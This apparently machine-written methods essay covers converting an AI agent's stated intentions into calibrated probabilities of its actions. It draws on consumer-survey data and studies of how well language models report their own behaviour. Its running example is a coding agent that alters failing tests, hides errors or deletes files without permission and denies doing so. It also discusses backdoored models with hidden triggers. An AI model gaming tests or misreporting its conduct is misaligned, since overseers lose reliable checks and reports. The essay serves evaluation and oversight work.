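A table in Juster's *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) has nearly the form the method needs. Households used the eleven-point card to state their chances of buying each of six appliances within twelve months: air conditioners, refrigerators, washing machines, clothes dryers, television sets and dishwashers. Six months later, interviewers asked what they had bought.

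Multiplying the table's purchase rates by its group sizes gives the number of purchases in each group. At zero on the scale, 35 and 36 purchases both round to the printed 1.7 percent, and the calculation here uses 36. The groups total 2,375 answers, excluding 19 with no stated probability. Juster treated the two ends of the scale as ranges, 0 to 5 percent and 95 to 100 percent, and used their midpoints. The other stated probabilities are the midpoints of their groups.

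| Point on the card | Stated probability | Logit | Purchases | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 percent | −3.66 | 36 of 2,111 | 1.7 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1 to 3 | 20 percent | −1.39 | 8 of 150 | 5.3 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 4 to 6 | 50 percent | 0 | 7 of 63 | 11.1 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 7 to 9 | 80 percent | 1.39 | 7 of 38 | 18.4 percent | 15.8 percent |
| 10 | 97.5 percent | 3.66 | 3 of 13 | 23.1 percent | 35.0 percent |

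Maximum likelihood gives a = −2.32 and b = 0.46. With 35 purchases in the first row instead of 36, the slope b would be 0.47. For example, a stated 20 percent has a logit of −1.39, so the forecast logit is −2.32 + 0.46 × (−1.39) = −2.96, which corresponds to odds of 0.052 and a probability of 4.9 percent.

The intercept lowers a stated 50 percent to 9 percent. Part of the reduction occurs because the statements covered twelve months and the purchases only six. But a 50 percent chance spread evenly over a year is still a 29 percent chance in the first six months, so most of the reduction reflects overstatement by people in the middle of the scale.

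The fitted rates are slightly too low for the three middle groups and much too high for the top group, where the curve forecasts 35 percent and 23 percent bought. That gap is fewer than two purchases. If the true rate were 35 percent, three or fewer of the 13 in that group would buy about 28 percent of the time. A more general check fits a separate rate to each of the five groups, which takes five parameters instead of two. This raises twice the log-likelihood by 1.5, whereas three unnecessary parameters would raise it by about 3 on average by chance. The straight line is good enough for these data, although the top group's 13 answers are too few to reliably reveal a poor fit there.

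### Answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and answers in words

The slope depends on the choice to treat an answer of zero as 2.5 percent. Replacing 2.5 and 97.5 percent with the card's own figures of 1 and 99 percent lowers the slope from 0.46 to 0.37, but changes no group's fitted rate by more than two percentage points. Two fitted slopes are therefore comparable only if both fits used the same rule for extreme answers.

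That choice also determines whether people overstated on average. Juster noticed that the average stated probability for twelve months was more than double the six-month purchase rate if answers of zero were counted as 2.5 percent, but less than double if they were counted as 0 percent. Using the counts above, the averages are 6.6 and 4.4 percent, and the purchase rate is 2.6 percent.

Replacing answers of 0 and 1 with values extremely close to them distorts the fit. By default, the main function in the BRcal software moves these answers by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, just enough to prevent a numerical error, which gives them logits of about −36 and 36. These points are so far from the others that the fitted line is nearly flat between them. On the appliance data, the slope is 0.045 and the forecasts for stated probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 percent are all between 8 and 9 percent, although the observed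 rates for those groups ranged from 5 to 18 percent.

It is better to choose the value that replaces a stated "0" before looking at the actions, based on the range of probabilities the answer could stand for. If a model answers in whole percents, "0" covers everything up to half a percent, so a quarter of a percent is a reasonable reading. The engineer can then try a few other values and see whether the forecasts change.

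Another option is to fit the line without the zeros and give them their own coefficient. On the appliance data, this sets the forecast for the zeros to their observed rate of 1.7 percent and lowers the forecast for the top group from 35 to 30 percent, closer to what happened. This may suit language models, since many of their answers are zeros. For example, Blandfort and Pawar found near-constant denials on two of their nine evaluations.

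Answers in words need the same treatment throughout. "No chance", "a small chance" and "quite likely" have no agreed numerical values, so each gets its own coefficient:

logit(p) = c_j for answer j

If the model has a separate coefficient for each answer and nothing else, the fitted probability for each answer is its observed action rate. Juster did the equivalent with a linear regression of car purchases. The constant was 0.112, the purchase rate of households with no plan, and the coefficient for "definitely" was 0.305, which together give the 42 percent of that group who bought. This approach needs enough data for each answer, while a line uses all the data to estimate two numbers. The separate coefficients also may not follow the order of the answers, as when a smaller share of "definite" than "probable" buyers bought a car.

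### How many observations there really are

The 2,394 answers about appliances came from 399 households, six from each. A household's six answers are not independent. Juster found that many of the purchases coincided with a move, and a family that moves may buy several appliances at once. The stated probabilities are also linked. A family with an 80 percent chance of buying one of four appliances might answer "8 in 10" for all four, when the correct answer for each is 2 in 10.

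Treating every answer as independent gives the slope of 0.46 a standard error of 0.06 and a 95 percent range of 0.35 to 0.58. In the worst case, the six answers from each household are copies of one another, so there are only 399 independent observations. The standard error is then larger by a factor of the square root of six, and the range is 0.17 to 0.75. The true uncertainty lies between these two cases.

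The conclusion that the statements contain some information holds even in the worst case. The sloping line raises twice the log-likelihood by 44 compared with one rate for everybody. Dividing this by six, as the worst case requires, leaves about 7, which is still above the usual threshold of 3.8.

Repeated runs of one situation cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that texts generated from one prompt share its difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model, so their scores vary together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such grouping on standard errors for Anthropic models. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times larger on a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times larger on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several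 languages.

Miller also gives a formula that shows what extra runs are worth. If an engineer tests *n* situations with *K* runs each, then

variance of the average = (variance between situations + average variance within a situation / K) / n

Suppose the engineer gives the coding agent 40 repair jobs and runs each 100 times, and the action rates average 6 percent with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between jobs. Treating all 4,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the base rate, but the correct figure is 1.0. Unlimited runs of the same 40 jobs would only reduce it to 0.95, while spreading the same 4,000 runs over 80 jobs would reduce it to 0.76. New jobs matter even more for estimating the slope, because a hundred runs of one job with one stated probability only determine the height of one point on the graph.

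The most direct way to get honest uncertainty for the fitted line is a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw situations at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep every run of each situation drawn, together with its stated intention.
3. Fit a and b to this new data set.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the range.

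The same procedure gives a range for any forecast when each fitted line is applied to the new statement. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) resampled 100 prompts 2,000 times, keeping each prompt's 100 runs together. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for resampling whole clusters. In the appliance data, each household would be a cluster, but the printed table doesn't show which answers came from the same household.

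If several situations are variants of each other, such as one repair job with three different deadlines, the engineer should draw the whole group as a unit. With only a handful of groups, the usual formulas for uncertainty ranges fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways to compute these ranges for small, grouped tests and found that only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups was adequate.

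### Testing against the base rate

A line with two fitted numbers will always look at least slightly useful on the data it was fitted to, so it has to be tested on other data. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) split its data into five parts, fitted the line on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. With paired data, all runs of the same situation must stay on the same side of the split, or the line will be tested on situations that were also used to fit it. Blandfort and Pawar kept related conditions together in the same way, and also set aside a further test set that they scored only once.

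Two scores are standard. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the action happened and 0 if it didn't. The *log score* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best expected score on either one by reporting the true probability. They differ most on confident mistakes. If an action happens after a forecast of 0.1 percent, it adds 6.9 to the total log score but just under 1 to the total Brier score.

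When the forecasts fall into groups, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the observed rate in each group. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed rate and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It is the same for all forecasts of the same events, and is 0.0250 for the appliance data.

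| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities, unchanged | 0.0145 | 0.0009 | 0.0386 | 0.152 |
| Base rate of 2.6 percent for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.119 |
| Fitted line | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0242 | 0.110 |

The stated probabilities score much worse than the base rate, even though they contain information that the base rate lacks. The fitted line removes nearly all of the calibration error. The resulting probabilities are only slightly better than the base rate, by 3 percent on the Brier score and 8 percent on the log score. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because they come from the same data as the fit. For comparison, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* reports that the German weather service regards a 5 percent improvement in the Brier score as the minimum for a good forecast.

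The fitted line cuts the Brier score by more than a third. Predicting the base rate for every household, as in the middle row, achieves almost all of that improvement without asking the households anything.

A *reliability diagram* gives more detail than a score. It plots the observed rate against the forecast, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Forecasts are usually sorted into bins first, but Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that the diagram can change with an arbitrary choice of bins. They instead choose the bins from the data by isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds bands that show how far chance alone could move the points from the diagonal. Those bands would be wide for the appliance data. With 3 purchases among 13 answers, the true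 rate at the top could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 54 percent, even before allowing for households that answered more than once.

### Why an increasing curve cannot improve the order

The resolution is 0.0009 both before and after the fit because the logit mapping always increases when b is positive. If *g* is any curve that always increases, and two situations have stated probabilities s₁ and s₂, then g(s₁) is greater than g(s₂) exactly when s₁ is greater than s₂, and the two are equal exactly when s₁ and s₂ are equal. The mapping therefore keeps every pair of situations in the same order, so any measure of discrimination that depends only on order stays the same.

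The most common measure of this kind is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a random case where it didn't, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC for the appliance data is 0.66, with or without the mapping.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any cut-off on the converted probabilities selects the same cases as some cut-off on the original statements. An engineer with time to review ten of the coding agent's jobs would choose the same ten using either the statements or the probabilities. The mapping helps with decisions that depend on how high the probability is, such as whether to review any jobs at all.

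Shen's data include a clear case of good calibration without discrimination. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 34 percent of a set of school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by 50 percentage points on average. Correcting the confidence with a logit line fitted to 200 other questions reduced the average error to 2 points. But the AUC of the corrected confidence was 0.52, so it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

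A negative slope reverses the order of every pair of forecasts, which turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, and a slope of zero makes every forecast equal. Unlike AUC, ordinary correlation coefficients depend on distances as well as order, so rescaling can change them a little without correcting the order of any pair. To improve the order, the engineer has to add information beyond the statement, such as the kind of task or the pressure it involves. The engineer can add each of these to the same regression as a term with its own coefficient.

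### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

In machine learning, this line is called Platt scaling. Platt devised it in 1999 for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose scores can be any real number and don't represent probabilities. The original formula is 1 / (1 + e^(Ax + B)), where x is the score. If x is the logit of a stated probability, this is the logit mapping with A = −b and B = −a. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) uses this same form to correct a model's confidence in database queries it has written.

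The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that Platt's curve pushes probabilities away from the centre and may cause overconfidence. This is a real risk if the formula's input is the probabilities themselves, because no choice of A and B leaves them unchanged. With logits as the input, a = 0 and b = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so forecasts that are already good can stay as they are.

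Temperature scaling uses the same line without an intercept. It divides the logit by a number T, so a = 0 and b = 1/T. This can make forecasts more or less extreme but can't move them across 50 percent. It therefore can't correct the forecasts for Juster's households, because those who said 50 percent would still get a forecast of 50 percent when 11 percent of them bought.

Language models have the same problem when they state their confidence. Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of questions, and in eight of the 22 combinations the models were nearly always confident but right less than half the time. Temperature scaling alone can't correct that. For one of these models, Gemma3-1B, the average error on the science questions fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling, and to 0.030 when an intercept was added. A coding agent that always says it won't misbehave would be wrong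 in the other direction if it often did, and it would need an intercept just as much.

### Alternatives to a single line

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never goes down. It starts with the observed rate for each statement. Wherever a stronger statement has a lower rate than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined rate, repeating this until no reversals remain. It would merge "probably" and "definitely" in the 1964 verbal car-buying plans into one group with a rate of about 50 percent. The appliance rates already rise at every step, so it would leave them unchanged, including the 23 percent at the top.

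In Shen's tests, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had similar calibration errors, but isotonic regression reduced the models' 20.2 distinct levels of confidence to 5.3 on average, and sometimes to one. Merging levels can turn a wrong order into a tie, but it can also erase real differences. Isotonic regression's step function also gives no guidance beyond the range of statements in the data, while a line at least gives an estimate there, even if it may be wrong. Paired data for language models are expensive to collect, so the line is a sensible place to start, with isotonic regression as a check on its shape.

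Market researchers also use the logistic formula in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their reactions to whole products. Sawtooth Software's *Purchase Likelihood Option* describes a version in which respondents rate how likely they are to buy single products. A regression on the logit-rescaled ratings then gives each feature a value. For a new product, the software adds up the values of its features to get a total *u* and computes e^u / (1 + e^u). Because the regression used no purchase data, the result estimates the likelihood of buying that people would state. Sawtooth Software notes that respondents tend to exaggerate and that users should treat the results as a relative gauge unless past experience shows how much to discount them. Conjoint analysis could predict what people would say about a new product, and the logit mapping could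 then convert that prediction into a probability of purchase.

The fit also requires choosing how many lines to use. A coding agent might alter tests, hide errors and delete files without permission, and it may be more honest about some of these behaviors than others. A single line for all of these behaviors ignores such differences, while separate lines may leave too little data for each. Shen's results show that the choice matters. For the combinations that temperature scaling could correct, one shared temperature left an average error of 0.157, one per question set left 0.155, and one for each model on each set left 0.072.

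A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between separate and shared fits, as *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) explains. Each kind of behaviour has its own intercept and slope, but the model treats these as draws from a common distribution, whose centre and spread are estimated from all the data. Suppose the file-deletion data alone suggest an intercept of −1 with a standard error of 1, while the intercepts for the agent's other behaviours average −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The two sources are equally precise, so the estimate for file deletion is about −2. With more file-deletion runs, the estimate would move towards the value that the file-deletion data alone suggest.

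*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used both approaches to analyse whether people succeeded at five laboratory tasks. It fitted one model with separate effects for each task and another with partially pooled effects, and chose a partially pooled version because it predicted left-out data better. The same comparison would work for paired data if whole situations are left out. Partial pooling assumes that the kinds of behaviour resemble one another. If an agent is candid about altering tests but denies ever deleting files, pooling will pull both fitted lines towards an average that describes neither, and only plenty of data on each kind can correct this.

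## Collecting statements and actions in pairs

To fit the line, an engineer needs one row of data for each situation: the stated intention, the number of runs and the number of runs with the action. Blandfort and Pawar have released measurements of roughly this kind for nine behavioural tests, which they collected to find out how well models know themselves. A line for one company's coding agent needs new data, and the engineer can collect them in five steps:

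1. Define the action exactly, and decide how to recognise it in the record of a run.
2. Draw situations from the intended use, and sort them into groups of related ones.
3. Ask the model about each situation.
4. Run the model many times in each situation, with a new session each time, and grade every run.
5. Fit the line on some groups and test it on the others.

Asking is the hardest part, because small differences in a question can change the answer and sometimes the behaviour as well.

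### Matching the question to the action

In 1937 Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then let them score their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with behaviour, most with similarly discouraging results, and some psychologists wanted to give up on attitudes. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failures to researchers asking about something general and then observing something specific.

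The remedy is to specify in the question the same action, target, context and time as in the observation, at the same level of detail. Psychologists call this the principle of compatibility, and it goes back to *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977). Suppose a researcher plans to count who enrols (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local community college (context) the next time the college offers it (time). The question should then be about exactly that. If the researcher will count enrolments anywhere in the next 12 months, the question should leave out the college.

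For the coding agent, the difference might look like this:

| Element | Loose question | Matched question |
|---|---|---|
| Action | cheat | change or delete a failing test so that it passes |
| Target | tests in general | the failing test in this job |
| Context | at work | with this code, these instructions, these tools and a one-hour deadline |
| Time | ever | in a single run, before handing in the job |

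The period a question covers is easy to overlook. An agent that alters the test in 6 percent of runs has a 99.8 percent chance of doing it at least once in 100 runs, so "Would you ever alter this test?" and "Will you alter it in this run?" have very different correct answers.

The evidence for the principle in people is strong. A meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only the match found that behaviour correlated at 0.54 with attitudes to that specific behaviour, but at 0.13 with general attitudes. In the studies that Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed, attitudes and behaviour were strongly related only when at least the target and the action matched. The nearest evidence for language models comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, whose questions about intentions specified all four elements and predicted behaviour in the same session far better than questions about traits did.

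In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen advises researchers to define the behaviour before they write any questions, and to repeat the definition in each one. To predict whether surgical patients will exercise for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for three months, the researcher asks how likely they are to do exactly that, and three months later asks whether they did.

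The statement and the action must also come from the same respondent. In the early 1930s, the sociologist LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, and virtually every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. He then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and nearly all the replies said no. One objection to the study is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. An engineer creates the same problem by questioning a model without the tools and standing instructions that the deployed agent has.

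General questions are still useful for predicting overall behaviour. In one study, attitudes to religion were poor predictors of single religious acts, but they correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a combined measure of 100 such acts. An agent's general statements about honesty might similarly help to predict its base rate over many jobs, even if they don't help to predict how it will act in a particular job. But this may not work well for models. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 23 aspects of how they carry out everyday tasks, such as when they ask the user questions. Models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched the most common observed behaviour on only about half of the 23.

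For long jobs, even a careful question can't include all the conditions the agent will act under. The engineer can describe how a repair job starts, but not what the agent will find in the code an hour later.

### Choosing situations and runs

The situations should come from the work being forecast. For the coding agent, they should be a random sample of the company's real repair jobs, including routine ones. In a blog post, Nottingham, who studies the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices, lists three places to observe behaviour: game-like environments, records of real use, and realistic scenarios written for the purpose. Records of real use are closest to what the engineer needs, but few people outside the model developers have them.

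Song and colleagues used published statistics on real use to decide which scenarios to write. They sorted the kinds of requests that people send to Claude into 17 domains and 86 subdomains, then wrote a task for each subdomain with a language model's help. Another model played the user, in writing styles drawn from real conversations, because agents behave quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient.

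Invented scenarios can be a poor substitute for real ones even when both fit the same description. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their nine tests, then tested the other models on them. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at only +0.14 with behaviour in the original tests. An engineer who invents tempting repair jobs may therefore measure action rates that don't apply to the company's own jobs.

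Asking the agent about a job takes much less compute than running it, so the engineer can ask about 1,000 jobs and then choose which ones to run. If the agent answers "0 percent" for 900 of them, it makes sense to run a sample of those and all of the other 100, because a wider range of statements gives a better estimate of the slope. Choosing jobs by the statement doesn't bias the line if the line has the right shape, since the fit only estimates how often the agent acts after a given statement. The engineer does need to correct the base rate for the uneven sample.

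Choosing runs by the action is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer builds the data set from old records and keeps every run in which the agent altered a test but only one in ten of the others. This multiplies the odds of the action by ten, so a true rate of 2 percent looks like 17 percent. It also raises the intercept by ln 10, or 2.30, which the engineer has to subtract before forecasting.

The number of runs per job limits how high the measured correlation can be. If the agent's action rates average 6 percent and have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between jobs, even a perfect forecaster would achieve a correlation of about 0.41 with rates measured over three runs per job. The limit is 0.76 with 20 runs and 0.93 with 100. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit for each model on each test by simulating the measurement noise, and dropped the combinations in which behaviour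 was too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. If the limit is unknown, a low correlation could mean that the statements are uninformative or that the measured action rates are too uncertain for anything to predict. Having few runs per job doesn't bias the fitted line, however.

Before looking at any results, the engineer should set aside whole groups of situations for the test. Jobs from the same software project share code, tests and habits, so each project should go entirely into either the fitting data or the test data. The engineer must also choose the wording of the question without using the test groups, because trying ten wordings and keeping the one that predicts best is a kind of fitting. Blandfort and Pawar froze their wordings before they scored their test set. They also left one of the nine tests out of the selection, to see how the wordings did on a behaviour that hadn't been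 used to choose them.

### Ways of asking

A question about a rate ("in how many of 100 runs would you alter the test?") gives a number that can be used directly in the formula. Its main weakness is that many of the answers are exactly zero. A verbal scale avoids false precision but takes more runs to fit. A yes-or-no question doesn't help with rare actions, because the right answer is always "no". The share of "yes" answers over many sessions measures how consistent the answers are, and it may not be close to the probability of the action.

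In a forced choice, the engineer describes two jobs and asks in which one the agent would be more likely to alter the test. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, these comparisons predicted behaviour better than direct questions about a rate, with average correlations of +0.22 and +0.04 respectively. On PropensityBench, where the direct answers were flat denials, the correlation for comparisons was +0.21. One likely reason comparisons do better is that they don't require the model to state an incriminating rate about itself. Blandfort and Pawar presented the options in both orders in case a model favoured whichever came first.

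Comparisons can go into the line once each situation has a score. The engineer chooses scores θ so that the model picks situation *i* over situation *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings of chess players. The mapping then becomes

logit(p) = a + b × θ

Adding the same number to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the scores show order and distance but not level, which has to come from the observed actions. To forecast a new job, the engineer also has to compare it with jobs that already have scores.

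Whatever the format, the engineer can ask in several wordings and average the answers. Let V be the variance of the stated logits between situations and W the extra variance that comes from the wording. With *m* wordings, the noise multiplies the slope by

V / (V + W / m)

If V and W are equal, using a single wording halves the slope, while averaging over five reduces it by a sixth. A line fitted to averages of five answers is therefore too steep for a single answer, so the engineer has to use the same number of wordings for fitting and for forecasting. Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share. Blandfort and Pawar found that their models' answers were quite reliable, so noise doesn't explain why the answers predicted so little.

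They also tried the list experiment, a survey technique for measuring embarrassing behaviour. Respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones, and the researcher compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive statement. The technique revealed nothing in the cases where direct questions had failed.

A more drastic approach is to train the model to report on itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies models with a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French after a rare code word. When asked whether anything is unusual about how it responds, such a model tends to describe itself as an ordinary helpful assistant. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each model they audit. They first find the pattern of internal activity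 that distinguishes how the model processes its own training data from how it processes ordinary prompts. The adapter keeps that pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. "Task-specific" refers to the adapter, and the questions stay general.

They tested the method on eight versions of one model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. On average, 66 percent of the questions produced a correct report, compared with 39 percent for an earlier method that uses one adapter for all models. Confident reports of a wrong behaviour fell from 59 to 29 percent of all responses. The reports also seem to reflect what the model has learned to do. At most 8 percent of questions produced a correct report while one model was still learning the French behaviour, but more than half did once the model had mostly learned it.

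The figure of 66 percent overstates how often a single response was correct, because a question counted as a success if any of five responses was correct. If each response were independently correct 13 percent of the time, about half of the questions would count as successes. The larger problem for the logit mapping is that these reports contain only the name of a behaviour, while the mapping requires a number that changes with the situation. An adapter could help the engineer decide which actions to ask about, but it requires access to the model's weights and training data, which customers of a commercial coding agent rarely have.

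### Neutral answers and refusals

Models often decline to commit, and how researchers treat those answers can decide the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time to produce a stated ranking for each model. A second ranking, of revealed preferences, came from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. The models had to pick a side in one version, but in the other they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

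| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher for many models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because a forced choice mixes firm preferences with weak or arbitrary ones, and neutral answers filter out the weak ones. But the models chose neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons, so for most models the higher correlation describes only the minority of cases in which they stated a preference. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, some models almost always chose them, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values. The measured gap between statement and behaviour therefore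 depends heavily on the options the researcher offers.

A forecasting tool should treat "it depends" as an answer with its own coefficient. If neutral answers were left out, the engineer would have no forecast for the jobs the agent was unsure about. A neutral answer may also mean that the question left out something important. If the agent says that it depends on whether the test itself is wrong, the engineer can add that fact to the description and ask again.

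A refusal to answer needs its own code too, because it is not a stated probability of zero. If the agent refuses in four of ten sessions and gives a probability in the other six, the engineer can average the six and add the share of refusals, *r*, as a second predictor:

logit(p) = a + b × logit(s) + c × r

If refusals go with more frequent misbehaviour, *c* will be positive.

The action rate depends on whether declined jobs are counted. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent alters the test 6 times, repairs the program honestly 54 times and declines the job 40 times. The action rate is 6 percent of all runs but 10 percent of the runs in which the agent did the job. The relevant figure is 6 percent if the company passes declined jobs to a human, and 10 percent if it resubmits them until the agent accepts. The data should record all three outcomes, and the question put to the agent should use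 the same denominator as the rate.

The agent should also have the same ways to stop or get help in the runs as in real use. If it can normally stop and ask a person for help, removing that option forces it into choices it would not otherwise face. The engineer can repeat runs that failed because a server crashed, since those failures don't reflect the agent's behavior. Runs in which the agent ran out of time should stay in the data under their own label, because these are probably the hard jobs, where the agent may be most tempted to cheat.

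### Grading the runs

Grading mistakes matter most when the action is rare. Suppose the agent alters the test in 2 percent of runs, and the grader catches 90 percent of these but also flags 3 percent of honest runs. The measured rate is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7 percent, which is more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged runs are honest.

For altered tests, a simple program can compare the test files before and after each run, and a person can check whether any change was legitimate. Vaguer actions need judgement. Song and colleagues used a language model that labelled each run three times without seeing which agent had produced it. Of four candidate models, they chose the one whose labels best matched those of three people, and it agreed with the majority in 84 percent of cases. That may be good enough to describe an agent's habits, but it would be far too low to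 measure an action that happens in 2 percent of runs. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, a model graded how general the correct reports were, and independent raters upheld only about 30 percent of the reports it had classed as broad. The engineer should therefore check a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs by hand, and keep the stated intention from the grader because it could influence the grade.

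### When asking changes the action

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) compared surveyed consumers with similar unsurveyed consumers to measure how much a survey changes the behaviour it asks about. They found that the link between underlying intention and purchase was 58 percent stronger in the surveyed group. A firm that fits its conversion to the people it surveyed and then applies it to everyone else will rely too much on stated intentions.

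Their model, which Heij and Franses (2006), in *Prediction beyond the Survey Sample*, extend to yes-or-no purchases, separates two effects of a survey. It can raise or lower everyone's purchases, and it can tie purchases more closely to intentions. In log-odds, the same idea gives

logit(p) = a + b × logit(s) + c × q + d × q × logit(s)

where *q* is 1 if the model answered the question earlier in the same session and 0 if it did not. The coefficient *c* is the effect on the level and *d* the effect on the slope. For example, take a = −1, b = 0.3, c = 0 and d = 0.5. An agent with a stated probability of 2 percent would then alter the test in 1.6 percent of runs if the engineer had just asked about it, and in 10 percent if nobody had.

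The effect of asking people about their intentions on what they then do is difficult to estimate in a survey of shoppers, because the people who weren't asked have no stated intentions. Researchers have to infer them from characteristics such as age and gender. Heij and Franses interviewed some supermarket customers on their way in and others only after they had finished shopping. Only 39 of the 360 customers bought the products in question, so the researchers copied the buyers' records until each appeared eight times. Their results therefore illustrate the method but can't establish how large the effect is. This difficulty doesn't arise with a language model, because the engineer can ask about every job in a separate session, including the jobs that the agent carries out without having seen the question.

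Kocielnik and colleagues tested how much this matters for 11 models on four tasks:

- *Risk-taking:* in a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties.
- *Sycophancy:* the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- *Honesty:* the model answers factual questions, rates its confidence, and later rates it again.
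- *Implicit bias:* the model sorts words in a test designed to detect stereotyped associations.

The questionnaire for each task asked about one of two opposite policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to be consistent. For each task, each model was tested on both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving 54 observations. The questionnaire and the task were in the same session in one arrangement, and in separate sessions with the same settings in the other.

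The first two columns of figures show how well stated intentions or attitudes correlated with behaviour. The last two show how well the statements agreed between the two arrangements, and how well the behaviour did.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Agreement of statements | Agreement of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
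| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

Separating the sessions eliminated the correlation for sycophancy but only weakened it for honesty. The effect varied as much between models as between tasks. Across all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions (+0.65 and +0.66). Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

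Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour had changed, not their statements. When the models answered questions about independent judgement in the same session as the sycophancy task, they almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion, apparently because the questionnaire worked like an instruction. When the questions were in another session, several of the same models gave way 75 to 100 percent of the time.

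This explanation fits sycophancy best. On the risk-taking task, the statements were less consistent between arrangements than the behaviour was, so unstable answers probably account for part of the weak correlation there. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models a range of personas in place of the varied settings, to see whether behaviour would then match statements more closely. The statements generally became steadier, but none of the nine models without a clear positive correlation in separate sessions gained one.

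The study is less informative about the slope of a logit mapping because its 54 observations differed in settings and policy but all used the same task. The correlations therefore show whether statements and behaviour vary together when the settings change, but an engineer needs to know whether they vary together from one repair job to the next.

It is safest to fit the line on data collected under the same conditions in which it will be used. If the engineer asks about jobs in advance and the agent later does them without having seen the question, the statement and the action in each pair must come from separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend this for any test meant to predict behaviour in real use. If the company instead opens every job by asking the agent whether it will alter the tests, the question is part of the situation, and every run used for the fit must include it.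 The company might keep the question because the sycophancy results suggest that asking it could improve behaviour.

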